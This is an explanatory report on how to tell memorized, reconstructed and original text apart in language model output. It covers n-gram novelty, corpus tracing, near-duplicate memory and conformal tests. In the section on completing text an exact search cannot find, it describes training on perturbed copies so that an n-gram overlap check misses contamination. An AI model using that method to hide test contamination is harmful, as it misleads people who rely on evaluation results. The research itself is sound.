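# Memory, reconstruction and original generation in language models: how to tell them apart

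## What counts as copying, reconstruction and original text

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a corpus, a very large collection of books, web pages, computer code and other writing. Some of its output repeats the corpus word for word, some follows patterns the model learned from thousands of texts, and some has no counterpart in anything written before. Readers often can't tell which from the output alone. The difference matters for deciding whom to credit for a text, whether a model worked out a dangerous procedure or repeated it from a web page, and whether a surprising result is a discovery.

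### How a model learns and writes

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the example of "This is preposterous!", which a model might receive as six tokens, three of them pieces of "preposterous". A vocabulary usually has between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens. The model consists of parameters, often billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of a network influences the next. During training, the model is given a passage from the corpus and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For example, a model trained on enough fairy tales gives "time" a high probability after "once upon a" (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025, *The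 Files Are in the Computer*).

A language model generates text one token at a time. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A selection rule picks one, the program adds it to the prompt, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A temperature setting adjusts how likely it is to draw improbable tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total.

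The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

P(passage | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

If a model gives each of fifty tokens a probability of 0.2, it will produce that exact passage about once in 10³⁵ attempts. At 0.99 per token, it will produce the passage about 60% of the time. A long exact match is therefore hard to attribute to chance. Greedy decoding can also mislead, because it produces a given passage either every time or never, whatever the passage's probability under sampling.

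The model doesn't look anything up in the training corpus during this loop. Everything it has learned is stored in the same parameters, which don't record which texts shaped them. A chatbot with a search engine can link to the pages it retrieves, but the model has no similar list of sources for what it learned in training.

The parameters also could not hold the whole corpus. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so any information a model had about a string must have been stored. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters would hold 3.6 gigabytes. They mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves roughly one bit for every 520 tokens. The estimate may not carry over to a model so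 much larger than the ones they tested, but the corpus would still not fit even if the estimate were off by a good deal. A model may still store some texts in full. Researchers have extracted the entire first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, as Cooper recounts in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026).

### Overlap, dependence and newness

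Someone who asks whether a model copied a text may be asking about overlap, dependence or newness to the world. Overlap is how closely the output matches something in the training corpus, in wording or in meaning. An output depends on a source if the model would not have produced it with that source left out of training. An output is new to the world if nobody had already written or found the same thing.

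Overlap is the easiest to check for anyone who has the corpus, but overlap with a text doesn't prove that the output depended on it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token sequences whose second half a model could supply exactly from the first, deleted those sequences from the corpus, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them, often because a near-duplicate, a text differing only in small ways, had survived the deletion. Others, such as counting sequences, were simple enough to work out. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%.

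Philosophers of creativity have long distinguished whether an idea is new from whether it depends on earlier work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) describes Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to their creator and ideas that are new in all of history. Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz got there first because, according to Maria Kronfeldner, another philosopher covered in the entry, Newton did not copy it. The American judge Learned Hand gave an extreme example in *Sheldon et al. v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation et al* (1936). He wrote that a man who had never known Keats's *Ode on a Grecian Urn* and "by some magic" composed it anew would be an author, even though his poem would match Keats's exactly.

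The opposite error, mistaking copied text for original text, is easier to make with language models. A model may repeat an obscure page that investigators cannot find in any collection they have. Outsiders often do not know what is in a commercial model's training data, so a search may find nothing only because it did not cover the source.

| Output | Does it match the corpus? | Did the model need that source? | Is it new to the world? |
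|---|---|---|---|
| A poem, word for word, from the only copy in the corpus | Yes | Yes | No |
| The numbers from 181 to 202 | Yes | No | No |
| A published theorem, absent from the corpus, that the model works out again | No | No | No |
| A passage from a page that nobody has found | Yes, but searches miss it | Yes | No, though it seems so |
| A new proof that rests on a lemma from one paper | In part | Yes | Yes |

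The last row matters because work can depend on a source and still be original, though people often treat the two as opposites. A mathematician who could not have finished a proof without someone else's lemma has still proved something, and should cite the lemma. Being new also doesn't make a result valuable. The product of two random 40-digit numbers is almost certainly new, but it wouldn't be considered a discovery.

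### What researchers mean by memorization

The vocabulary is not fully settled. Cooper and Grimmelmann, writing for lawyers, say a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone could obtain from the model, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Regurgitation is the generation of such a copy, whether or not the user intended it. Extraction is regurgitation that the user intended. On this account, memorization happens in the model during training, and regurgitation is a symptom of it.

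Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, put the same idea in terms of probability. A model has memorized a training text if it encodes information about that specific text and so gives it unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output a text it has memorized. A model can memorize a passage that no prompt reliably brings out, so a failed extraction does not rule out memorization.

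A model's output can match text that was not in its training data. For example, a capable chatbot will repeat a sentence when asked, whether or not it was trained on that sentence. For this reason, Liu and colleagues call a correct continuation a "completion" and reserve "extraction" for completions that someone has confirmed as training text. Cooper gives the field's minimum length for a match as 50 tokens, about 37 words, because common phrasing can account for shorter matches.

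Morris and colleagues object that output cannot prove memorization at all. Suppose the corpus contains the question "What is 2^100?" with its 31-digit answer. A model that has learned arithmetic could give those digits without having stored that line. They propose to measure memorization as compression. The more probable a model finds a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode the text with the model's help, and some of that saving comes from general knowledge of language and arithmetic. To remove that part, they compare the model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge. In practice the quantity they call unintended memorization comes to

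log₂ [P(text | trained model) ÷ P(text | reference model)],

or zero where the reference model does at least as well. If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻⁵⁰, the trained model holds 150 bits about that passage beyond what general knowledge explains.

The dispute is smaller than it first looks, because both sides count as evidence only the excess over what a competent model would have predicted anyway. Cooper and colleagues set that baseline with comparable texts the model cannot have seen, while Morris and colleagues use a second model. From here on, this report uses memorization and extraction as Cooper and colleagues define them, and regurgitation to mean output that copies training text exactly or nearly so, whatever the user intended.

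### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Even an exact copy of training text can come about in different ways. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted such copies using Pythia, a family of openly available models from the research group EleutherAI. The models suited the purpose because their corpus, a deduplicated version of a collection called the Pile, is public, so the researchers could check every match against it. A sequence counted as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They then applied these rules:

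- **Recitation:** the corpus contains at least six duplicates of the sequence. Typical cases are software licences, Bible verses and web-page boilerplate.
- **Reconstruction:** the sequence follows a template, either a short unit that repeats or numbers that rise by a fixed step, as in "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". The model can learn the template and fill in the rest.
- **Recollection:** the sequence is neither much duplicated nor a template of those two kinds, yet the model reproduces it after few exposures.

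The figure of six was based on how predictable sequences were to the 12-billion-parameter model. Among rare sequences, those it had memorized were far more predictable than those it had not. This difference was widest at six duplicates and almost vanished among heavily duplicated texts.

All three categories grew with the size of the model, but at very different rates.

| Memorized sequences | 70 million parameters | 12 billion parameters | Growth |
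|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | 362,550 | 1,566,369 | 4.3 times |
| Reconstruction | 30,430 | 55,114 | 1.8 times |
| Recollection | 18,468 | 249,733 | 13.5 times |

Prashanth and colleagues report that recollection rose from 4.49% of memorized sequences in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest. Their counts for the largest model give 13.3%, so the rise was probably steeper than they state. They also report a sudden increase in reconstruction near the end of training, from 3.01% to 4.10%, and suggest that the model may have learned more complex templates, but by their counts the share fell to 2.9%. Either set of figures supports the main result that small models extend simple patterns almost as well as large ones, while large models retain many more rare texts.

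Prashanth and colleagues acknowledge that their templates are very narrow and that any stereotyped pattern might allow reconstruction. Their samples of recollection include computer code in which a function numbered 5 returns item 5 and a function numbered 6 returns item 6. A person would call that a template, but their rule did not detect it. Other samples come from scripture and legal opinions, where the exact string is rare but close variants probably are not. Recollection is therefore whatever the other categories leave over, and some of it belongs in them. The test also uses only 32 tokens, or about 24 words, which is short by Cooper's standard. Prashanth and colleagues add that recitation and reconstruction might largely disappear under counterfactual memorization, which measures how much better models do on a text when it was in their training data.

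A deeper limit is that the rules are based only on the text and the corpus, so the model's internal workings have to be guessed. A model could, for example, have stored a list of numbers that it could also have produced by counting. Still, there is some evidence that the categories reflect a real difference. When the researchers tried to predict which sequences a model would memorize, using a separate statistical model for each category was generally more accurate than using one for all sequences or using an automatically chosen three-way split. The category-based approach did poorly on recollection, where many of the sequences it predicted would be memorized were not.

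Cooper and Grimmelmann use "reconstruction" in nearly the opposite sense from Prashanth and colleagues. They mean obtaining a near-exact copy of a text from the model by any means, including prompting, and a successful reconstruction shows that the model memorized the text. For Prashanth and colleagues, a reconstructed sequence is one that the model may never have stored. From here on, this report uses the word in the second sense, extended beyond number patterns to mean producing a text or a result from learned patterns and parts, without needing a stored copy of the whole.

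### Four texts between copying and original work

Suppose a model produces a common software licence, the numbers from 181 to 202, a paraphrased news story and the first proof of a theorem.

The licence is recitation. It matches the corpus exactly and is not new to anyone. Its dependence on the training data is harder to describe, because the corpus may hold thousands of copies. Deleting one file would make no difference, but deleting every copy and variant would probably leave the model unable to produce the text. Any claim about dependence therefore has to specify which data would be removed.

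The list matches just as exactly, so by wording it belongs next to the licence at the copying end of the range. Prashanth and colleagues found this same run of numbers among their memorized sequences, with two duplicates in the corpus. But a model that can count would presumably write it even if every copy were removed from the corpus, so it depends on a source far less than the licence does.

A thorough paraphrase of the news story may not share even ten consecutive tokens with the original, so a test for exact continuation would not detect it. If only one newspaper reported the story, the names, figures and sequence of events all come from that article, and only the phrasing is new. If fifty outlets carried it, the model may not have needed any particular one. If the user pasted the article into the prompt, the paraphrase is no evidence of what the training corpus contains.

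The proof is furthest from copying, but parts of it may still be copied or reconstructed. It may open with a standard textbook definition, continue with a routine calculation that the model reconstructs from many similar ones, and use a lemma from a single paper before it reaches a step that no one had thought of. Pham, in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), reports a comparable mixture in a different kind of language model, one that generates text by repairing corrupted tokens. Within one sequence, the model recalls some tokens confidently and is uncertain about others. A search for matching text would find the definition first and might miss the lemma if the notation had changed. Whether the proof is new depends on the remaining step, which a mathematician would have to check against the literature separately.

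## Comparing outputs with the training text

The most direct way to check whether a model copied a passage is to search for it in the training corpus. The search measures overlap, and the result depends on what counts as a match. A search for identical text will miss a copied paragraph in which every tenth word differs. A looser search will find it, along with many passages that merely share a subject. Both searches need the whole corpus, so researchers mostly work with models whose training data is public, such as Pythia.

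### Exact matches

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, so "once upon a" is a 3-gram. The n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that do not appear in the corpus. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) illustrates this with the output "lloyd" and a corpus that contains only the words "hello" and "world", treating each letter as a token.

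| n | n-grams in "lloyd" | Not in the corpus | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l, l, o, y, d | y | 1/5 |
| 2 | ll, lo, oy, yd | oy, yd | 2/4 |
| 3 | llo, loy, oyd | loy, oyd | 2/3 |
| 4 | lloy, loyd | lloy, loyd | 2/2 |

Novelty rises with n, because a run is new whenever any part of it is new. Merrill and colleagues also record, for each position in the output, the length of the longest run that ends there and appears in the corpus. For "lloyd", those lengths are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1, which average 1.4. A higher average means more overlap, and the maximum is the length of the longest match.

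These numbers mean little without a comparison, usually with new text written by people. Almost every pair of words in ordinary prose has appeared somewhere before, and almost no run of fifty words has, whether a person or a model wrote it.

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, compared models' outputs with their training text using a set of tests called RAVEN. They studied four kinds of model, the largest of which was OpenAI's GPT-2. Each model received 1,000 prompts from documents held out of its training data and wrote roughly 1,000 words after each. The researchers compared this text with what the human author had written at the same point. For the models trained on Wikipedia articles, 2% to 3% of two-word runs were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For three-word runs, the figures were 17% to 22% and 31%. For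 runs longer than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text.

The models did more than paste passages together. GPT-2 coined words such as "IKEA-ness", and 74% of the sentences from a model called Transformer-XL had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had. But GPT-2 also copied passages of more than 1,000 words from its training text. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repetition in the corpus was the cause. The Wikipedia collection has 159 formulaic articles about individual years of the Boat Race, a rowing contest, and three of the models generated a 100-word passage that appears in the collection 56 times. A few such passages among a thousand samples hardly change an average, so a model can score high on novelty even if it copied some of its outputs at length.

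McCoy and colleagues found that letting a model choose less probable words made its text more novel but lowered the quality. They measured quality only roughly, by how predictable the text was to another model. The trade-off is unsurprising, since a string of random words would score as extremely novel.

GPT-2's corpus was small by later standards. Merrill and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia and the Pile, which holds 334 billion tokens. They built an index, Rusty-DAWG, that finds matches of any length in time that does not grow with the size of the corpus. Their human-written text came from Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete.

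| Length of run | New in text by Pythia (12 billion parameters) | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The model's text is slightly more novel than human text over short runs but repeats more over long ones, which is close to the reverse of RAVEN's result. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the larger models and corpus may explain the difference. Sampling methods probably contributed too, since McCoy and colleagues sampled only from the 40 most probable words, which excludes many unfamiliar pairs, whereas Merrill and colleagues sampled from the whole vocabulary.

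The studies also used different human baselines. When Merrill and colleagues tried the Pile's own held-out documents as a baseline, a quarter of them shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, and 2.4% matched it for their full 1,000 tokens. Pythia's text looked more novel than these documents for runs of every length. RAVEN also used held-out text as its human baseline. If that text overlapped with the training data in the same way, it would have looked less original over long runs than it was.

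Larger models repeated more. The average longest match rose from 4.2 tokens in the smallest Pythia model to 6.2 in the largest, compared with 4.7 in human text. The method of choosing tokens mattered even more. With ordinary sampling, 93% of the largest model's 10-token runs were new. A temperature of 0.5 lowered this to 71%, and greedy decoding to 69%. Beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable overall, was the most extreme case. With eight candidates, it produced a document containing a run of 408 tokens from the training data. A model's copying rate therefore depends on its settings. These rates are also a poor guide to ordinary chats, because they come from models writing freely.

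Many of the matches were of little interest in themselves. For example, one 64-token run from a standard software licence occurs 45,000 times in the Pile, so reproducing it counts as recitation as Prashanth and colleagues define it.

### Tracing an output to its corpus

Novelty scores summarise many outputs, but a reader with one answer usually wants to know where a particular sentence appeared before. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that looks this up for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The tool searches everything the model was trained on, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, and takes around 4.5 seconds for a typical answer of 450 tokens.

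The search is fast because it uses a sorted index called a suffix array. The index takes the text from each position in the corpus to the end and lists these strings in dictionary order, so copies of the same phrase are next to each other. To find the longest match for a stretch of the answer, the program looks up where that stretch would fall in the list and checks the entries on either side. One of those two entries always shares the longest opening with the stretch, so a single lookup is enough.

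OLMoTrace does this from every position in the answer and discards matches that lie inside longer ones. It then multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer. This favours long runs and rare words over stock phrases. The program retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining match and ranks them by how well their vocabulary fits the prompt and answer. The documents are often only loosely relevant. When GPT-4o rated the relevance of the first document shown, the average was 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

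In one demonstration, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same words in fan fiction about hobbits. In another, OLMo solved a combinatorics competition problem, and the tool found one step of the calculation, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the training data. Neither match shows that the output depended on the document, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as citations for it.

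Exact matching also fails when someone has edited the source. For example, a programmer can rename every variable without changing what the program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code altered in this way. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Each renamed variable breaks a long match into short pieces that also occur in many unrelated programs.

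### Near-duplicates

Comparisons of prose have the same weakness. *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (2022) points out that McCoy and colleagues never compared the text they counted as novel with the training samples it resembled, so some of it could have been copied with light rewording.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, allows for small changes. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Counted in words, "the cat sat on the mat" is two edits away from "the black cat sat on a mat". Edit distance works well for comparing two passages, but comparing an output with every passage in a corpus of trillions of tokens this way would take far too long.

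MinHash is a faster method for finding similar documents. It treats each document as a set of n-grams and estimates the share of n-grams that two documents have in common:

J(A, B) = n-grams in both A and B ÷ n-grams in either A or B

A hash function assigns each n-gram a number that is fixed but effectively random, and the program keeps only the smallest number from each document. Every n-gram in the two documents combined is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the documents' smallest numbers match exactly when both contain that n-gram. The chance of a match is therefore J. The program repeats this with many hash functions and uses the proportion of matches to estimate J. It can then group likely duplicates without comparing their full texts.

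Small, scattered edits can sharply lower a MinHash similarity score. A passage of 100 tokens contains 96 overlapping 5-grams. Changing one token in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 91 of their 101 distinct 5-grams, a similarity of 0.90. Changing ten evenly spaced tokens alters fifty 5-grams, so the versions share 46 of 146, a similarity of 0.32, although 90% of the words are the same and any reader would recognise the passage.

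Developers use these methods to clean a corpus before training. A common procedure deletes repeated runs of 50 tokens or more, and MinHash removes documents that are close copies of others. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that models trained on a cleaned corpus generated about a tenth as much memorized text as models trained on the original. The measurement counted only exact matches, so the result doesn't show what the models learned from altered copies.

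Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested altered copies. They used a language model to write 100 sequences of 100 tokens each, and placed ten copies of each sequence at random points in a public-domain book. One copy of each was exact, and in each of the other nine they replaced the same number of tokens, at different places. They then further trained an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books and checked whether its probabilities distinguished the original sequences from 100 similar ones it had never seen.

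The result is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sequence from the training data gets a higher familiarity score from the model than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Copies of each sequence in training | AUC | Longest run shared by two copies (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 | 100 tokens |
| Ten copies, 4 tokens changed | 0.87 | 61 tokens |
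| Ten copies, 8 tokens changed | 0.84 | 42 tokens |
| Ten copies, 16 tokens changed | 0.78 | 26 tokens |
| Ten copies, 32 tokens changed | 0.68 | 14 tokens |
| One exact copy | 0.59 | none |

If the altered copies had contributed nothing, every result would have been close to 0.59. Even with almost a third of the tokens changed, the model had learned something about the original from fragments. Data cleaning would often miss these copies. When the researchers spaced four changes evenly, the longest shared run averaged 41 tokens, which is too short for a 50-token filter to catch. The AUC was still 0.86.

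In *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye extended the work to four models from different developers. They expressed the effect of an altered copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact one. The fraction was 0.60 to 0.65 for a copy with 10% of its tokens replaced, so two such copies had more effect than one exact copy. It was 0.13 to 0.19 for a copy with half its tokens replaced. Copies also kept much of their effect when extra tokens interrupted them. In one model, the fraction was 0.83 for a copy with a random token inserted after every twenty.

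It made little difference whether the replacement words preserved the meaning. Paraphrases helped a model memorize a text mainly through the words they shared with it. These experiments therefore measured memory for wording, and we can learn little from them about how a model picks up an idea from several differently worded accounts.

Altered copies are common in real corpora. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a training dataset whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. Sequences with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 within ten edits and more than 20,000 within fifty. Studies that count only exact copies will therefore underestimate how often a model was trained on a text or its near-copies. This affects the category that Prashanth and colleagues call recollection, because a sequence with two exact copies in the Pile may have had many more near-copies.

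The experiments used small models and artificial sequences. An AUC of 0.87 shows a statistical trace across many sequences, but it doesn't mean that the model could write out any of them. In the later study, however, altered copies raised the risk of near-exact extraction about as much as they raised the statistical trace.

### Completing text that an exact search cannot find

Mosaic memory helps explain why the model that Liu and colleagues retrained could still complete about 40% of the deleted sequences. They counted a text as part of the corpus if it shared at least one n-gram with any document there. With n set to 50, the full length of the sequences, a copy with one token changed no longer counted. For the stricter filtering they set n to 5, so any five consecutive tokens in common counted. The share of completions stayed fairly stable across models from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

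Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with a version of OLMo 2 that they trained themselves. Their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences without having seen any of them verbatim. The effect therefore occurs in more than one model, though the gap between 74% and 40% means little on its own because the models and corpora differ.

Liu and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence that language models independently compose passages that people have also written. In a follow-up, they picked some of the surviving sequences at random and searched the original corpus for text within 20 edits. Every sequence they checked had a near-duplicate there, and they found no case that went beyond rebuilding a text from similar texts or continuing a recognisable pattern. The search needed a lot of computation and they ran it on only a few sequences, so exceptions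 may exist. But if independent composition were common, stricter filtering would not have removed nearly all the completions. The experiment is good evidence that exact matching is a poor definition of what a model has seen.

Liu and colleagues also exploited the gap deliberately. They took a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, too recent for the models to have seen, and made 2,000 versions of it with different tokens replaced at random. They built the versions to share no run of tokens of a given length with the original. After training on these versions, a model with only half a billion parameters could complete the post word for word, even when about half the tokens had been replaced. A developer could use the same method to train a model on the answers to a test and truthfully report that an n-gram check had found no overlap.

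Looser definitions carry the opposite risk, because unrelated documents about the same subject will often share five consecutive tokens. Liu and colleagues doubt that any single value of n works for all purposes. Changing the cut-off also can't show how likely a match was to arise by chance, which has to be estimated from the model's probabilities.

### Matches in meaning

Edit distance and MinHash also miss thorough paraphrases, so researchers use embeddings to find them. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers can then define an output's semantic novelty as the distance between its embedding and that of the nearest text in the corpus.

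Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Attributability*, applied this definition to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models. They divided the training corpora into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens and computed an embedding for each. For every output, they retrieved the 100 chunks with the closest embeddings. They then used a slower model to compare the output with each candidate token by token, taking context into account, and kept the best match.

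The raw similarity scores are hard to interpret, because even human text that is certainly absent from the corpus resembles something in it. Davydov and colleagues therefore divided by the score for human writing of the same kind:

score = similarity of the output to its nearest corpus text ÷ average similarity of human text to its nearest corpus text

A score of 1 means the output is as close to the corpus as new human text is. Higher scores mean the output is closer to the corpus, and so less novel.

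For open-ended writing, the human baseline was 1,210 long documents from Reddit and scientific papers. Given the first 1,000 tokens of a document, SmolLM wrote continuations about as novel as the human ones, and SmolLM2's were slightly less novel. Without a document to continue, both models stayed closer to their training data; longer outputs were generally further from it, but never as far as the human text. On question-answering tests, the larger SmolLM2 models stayed closer to the corpus than the smaller ones, in line with Merrill and colleagues' earlier finding that larger models repeat more.

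Those tests included only correct answers. Solutions to school mathematics problems scored near 1, presumably because there are few ways to set out a simple sum. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, most models scored below 1. SmolLM2 models with instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) gave more novel answers than those without it.

One question was what happens if you swallow gum. The untuned model's answer, that it is not harmful, scored 4.88. The tuned model's answer, a warning that gum can block the digestive system and should not be swallowed, scored 0.51. Davydov and colleagues count the second answer as correct and attribute its novelty to the added detail. But the warning is familiar, and it fits poorly with the reference answer, that gum passes through the body. The first answer is also a single short sentence, so the difference in length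 may have affected the scores, even though the method tries to correct for it.

A mathematics example raises more doubt about individual scores. Two models had to work out how long a car travelling at half of 60 miles an hour takes to cover 480 miles. Both halved 60, divided 480 by 30 and got 16 hours, in nearly the same words. One solution scored 1.31 and the other 0.73, on opposite sides of the human baseline, but the solutions are too similar for this difference to show that one was copied and the other original. Davydov and colleagues intend the scores for comparing groups of outputs and warn against using them to identify memorized content or settle copyright claims.

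The group results were checked in several ways. One person compared 149 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which, and their choice of the more novel or creative answer matched the scores 83% of the time. Using different human reference answers changed the size of the scores and reversed the order of the two tuned SmolLM2 models, but tuned models still scored as more novel than untuned ones.

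Nonsense is a harder problem because it is far from everything in the corpus, so distance alone cannot separate it from a new idea. In samples of 50 unprompted outputs, the researchers judged 12% to 16% incoherent for three of the four SmolLM2 models, and none for the fourth. They had to remove these outputs by hand, but the trends persisted without them.

Text containing a new idea can also be semantically close to existing text. A proof of an open conjecture may closely resemble an earlier paper that states the conjecture, defines the same objects and proves a special case. The step that makes the proof new may barely change its embedding. Semantic distance is more useful for finding sources that exact matching has missed, so that a person can read them, than for establishing that no source exists.

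### New wording and creative writing

Some researchers have used n-gram novelty as a measure of creativity. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared it with the judgment of 26 professional writers. The writers closely read passages of fiction, about half of them written by people and half by language models. The human passages came from the *New Yorker*, and most of the others came from two OLMo models, whose training data is public. For each highlighted expression, the writers said whether it made sense alone, whether it fitted its context, and whether it was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions.

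The study scored n-gram novelty by how surprising each word was, given the longest run of words before it that appeared in the corpus. Across 8,618 annotations, an increase of one standard deviation in novelty was associated with nearly double the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative. Yet writers judged expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty not creative about 91% of the time.

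That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the writers called only about 7% of all the annotated expressions novel, so a large majority of almost any group would have failed the test. The more useful finding is that n-gram novelty is informative but identifies creative expressions poorly. No annotator considered creative about 79% of the distinct expressions in the top quarter by n-gram novelty, and a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty.

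A human author wrote "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers". The word sequences are ordinary, but a writer who annotated the sentence admired how it foreshadowed events in the story. GPT-5 wrote of someone who prayed "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". Few people have probably written that before, but an annotator judged that it did not work in its context.

For the OLMo models, expressions with more novel wording were less likely to fit their context. Saakyan and colleagues found no such relationship in the human passages. They also tested GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, two leading commercial models of 2025. The odds that a writer would call an expression creative were about half as high for these models as for human text. However, each model contributed only five passages, and the researchers could only approximate how novel the wording was because they had no access to the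 models' training data.

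## Measuring how likely a model is to produce a text, against matched controls

When a model reproduces a passage from its training corpus, it may have memorized the passage or guessed it. A capable model can guess a lot of ordinary text, such as set phrases, lists and the second half of a famous name. We can test for memory by comparing how readily the model produces training passages and similar passages it has never seen. If it produces the unseen passages just as readily, its success with the training passages is no evidence of memory. Searching the corpus can't separate the two explanations, because the passage is there in both cases.

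In an extreme example, Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a version of OLMo tuned to follow requests, to repeat the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia articles word for word. It succeeded with 70.1% of 3,000 articles from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 written later. Someone who tested only the first group could have mistaken the result for evidence that the model had memorized most of those articles.

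The same problem arises when the model isn't instructed to repeat the text. Given 50 tokens of an article, the untuned version of the model predicted the next token correctly for 65% of training passages and 58% of unseen ones.

Models reproduce repetitive text more easily. In *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) grouped training passages by how many edits separated the model's continuation from the original, then measured each group's entropy, which is low when a few tokens make up most of the text. For OLMo 2 7B, the correlation between edits and entropy was 0.945, so the groups that the model reproduced more closely also tended to be less varied. Such text may be easier to store as well as easier to guess, and the correlation alone does not show how much each contributes.

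### The probability of a continuation

Researchers usually split a training passage into a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens each, give the model the prefix, and check whether greedy decoding produces the suffix. The probability of the suffix s given the prefix p, written P(s | p), is more informative than this yes-or-no result.

Computing this probability doesn't require generating any text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) explain in *How much more extraction risk do we find* that running the model once over the prefix and suffix together gives its predictions at every position. The researchers look up the probability of each suffix token and multiply the results. For top-k sampling, they first rescale the probabilities of the top k tokens at each position to add up to one. If any suffix token falls outside the top k, the whole suffix has a probability of zero.

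Their example is a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that begins "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy". Given the prefix, Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model, produces the exact suffix with probability 0.1431, or about once in seven attempts. Greedy decoding never produces the suffix because it always chooses a slightly more probable version that ends in an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so a yes-or-no test would record this passage as a failure.

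Some studies have counted a 50-token suffix as extracted if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.001. This requires the model to give the right token a probability of about 0.87 on average (the geometric mean) for 50 tokens in a row. But a fixed cut-off doesn't account for how predictable the text is. A probability of 0.001 would be remarkably high for a paragraph of a new novel but very low for the next 50 tokens of a numbered list.

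### The conformal test

Cooper and colleagues set the cut-off with a conformal test, a standard statistical method that compares a new score with the ranking of earlier ones. The procedure has six steps:

1. The researchers fix the model, the prompts, the method of choosing tokens and the score, which is normally the probability of the suffix.
2. They choose candidates, passages that they know or suspect are in the training data.
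3. They collect N matched controls, passages that the model cannot have seen but that resemble the candidates in source, format and length.
4. They choose a false-positive rate, α, which is how often they are willing to call an unseen passage memorized.
5. They rank the controls from the highest score to the lowest, calculate K = α × (N + 1), rounded down, and take the Kth-highest control score as the threshold.
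6. They score each candidate in the same way and call it memorized only if it scores above the threshold. A tie does not count.

Suppose there are 99 controls and the researchers choose a rate of 5%. K is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. If the five highest scores are 0.02, 0.008, 0.003, 0.0009 and 0.0004, a candidate with a score of 0.0005 passes, even though four controls score higher.

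If the candidate were another unseen passage of the same kind, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it would rank in the top five 5% of the time. This holds for any distribution of scores because the reasoning depends only on ranks.

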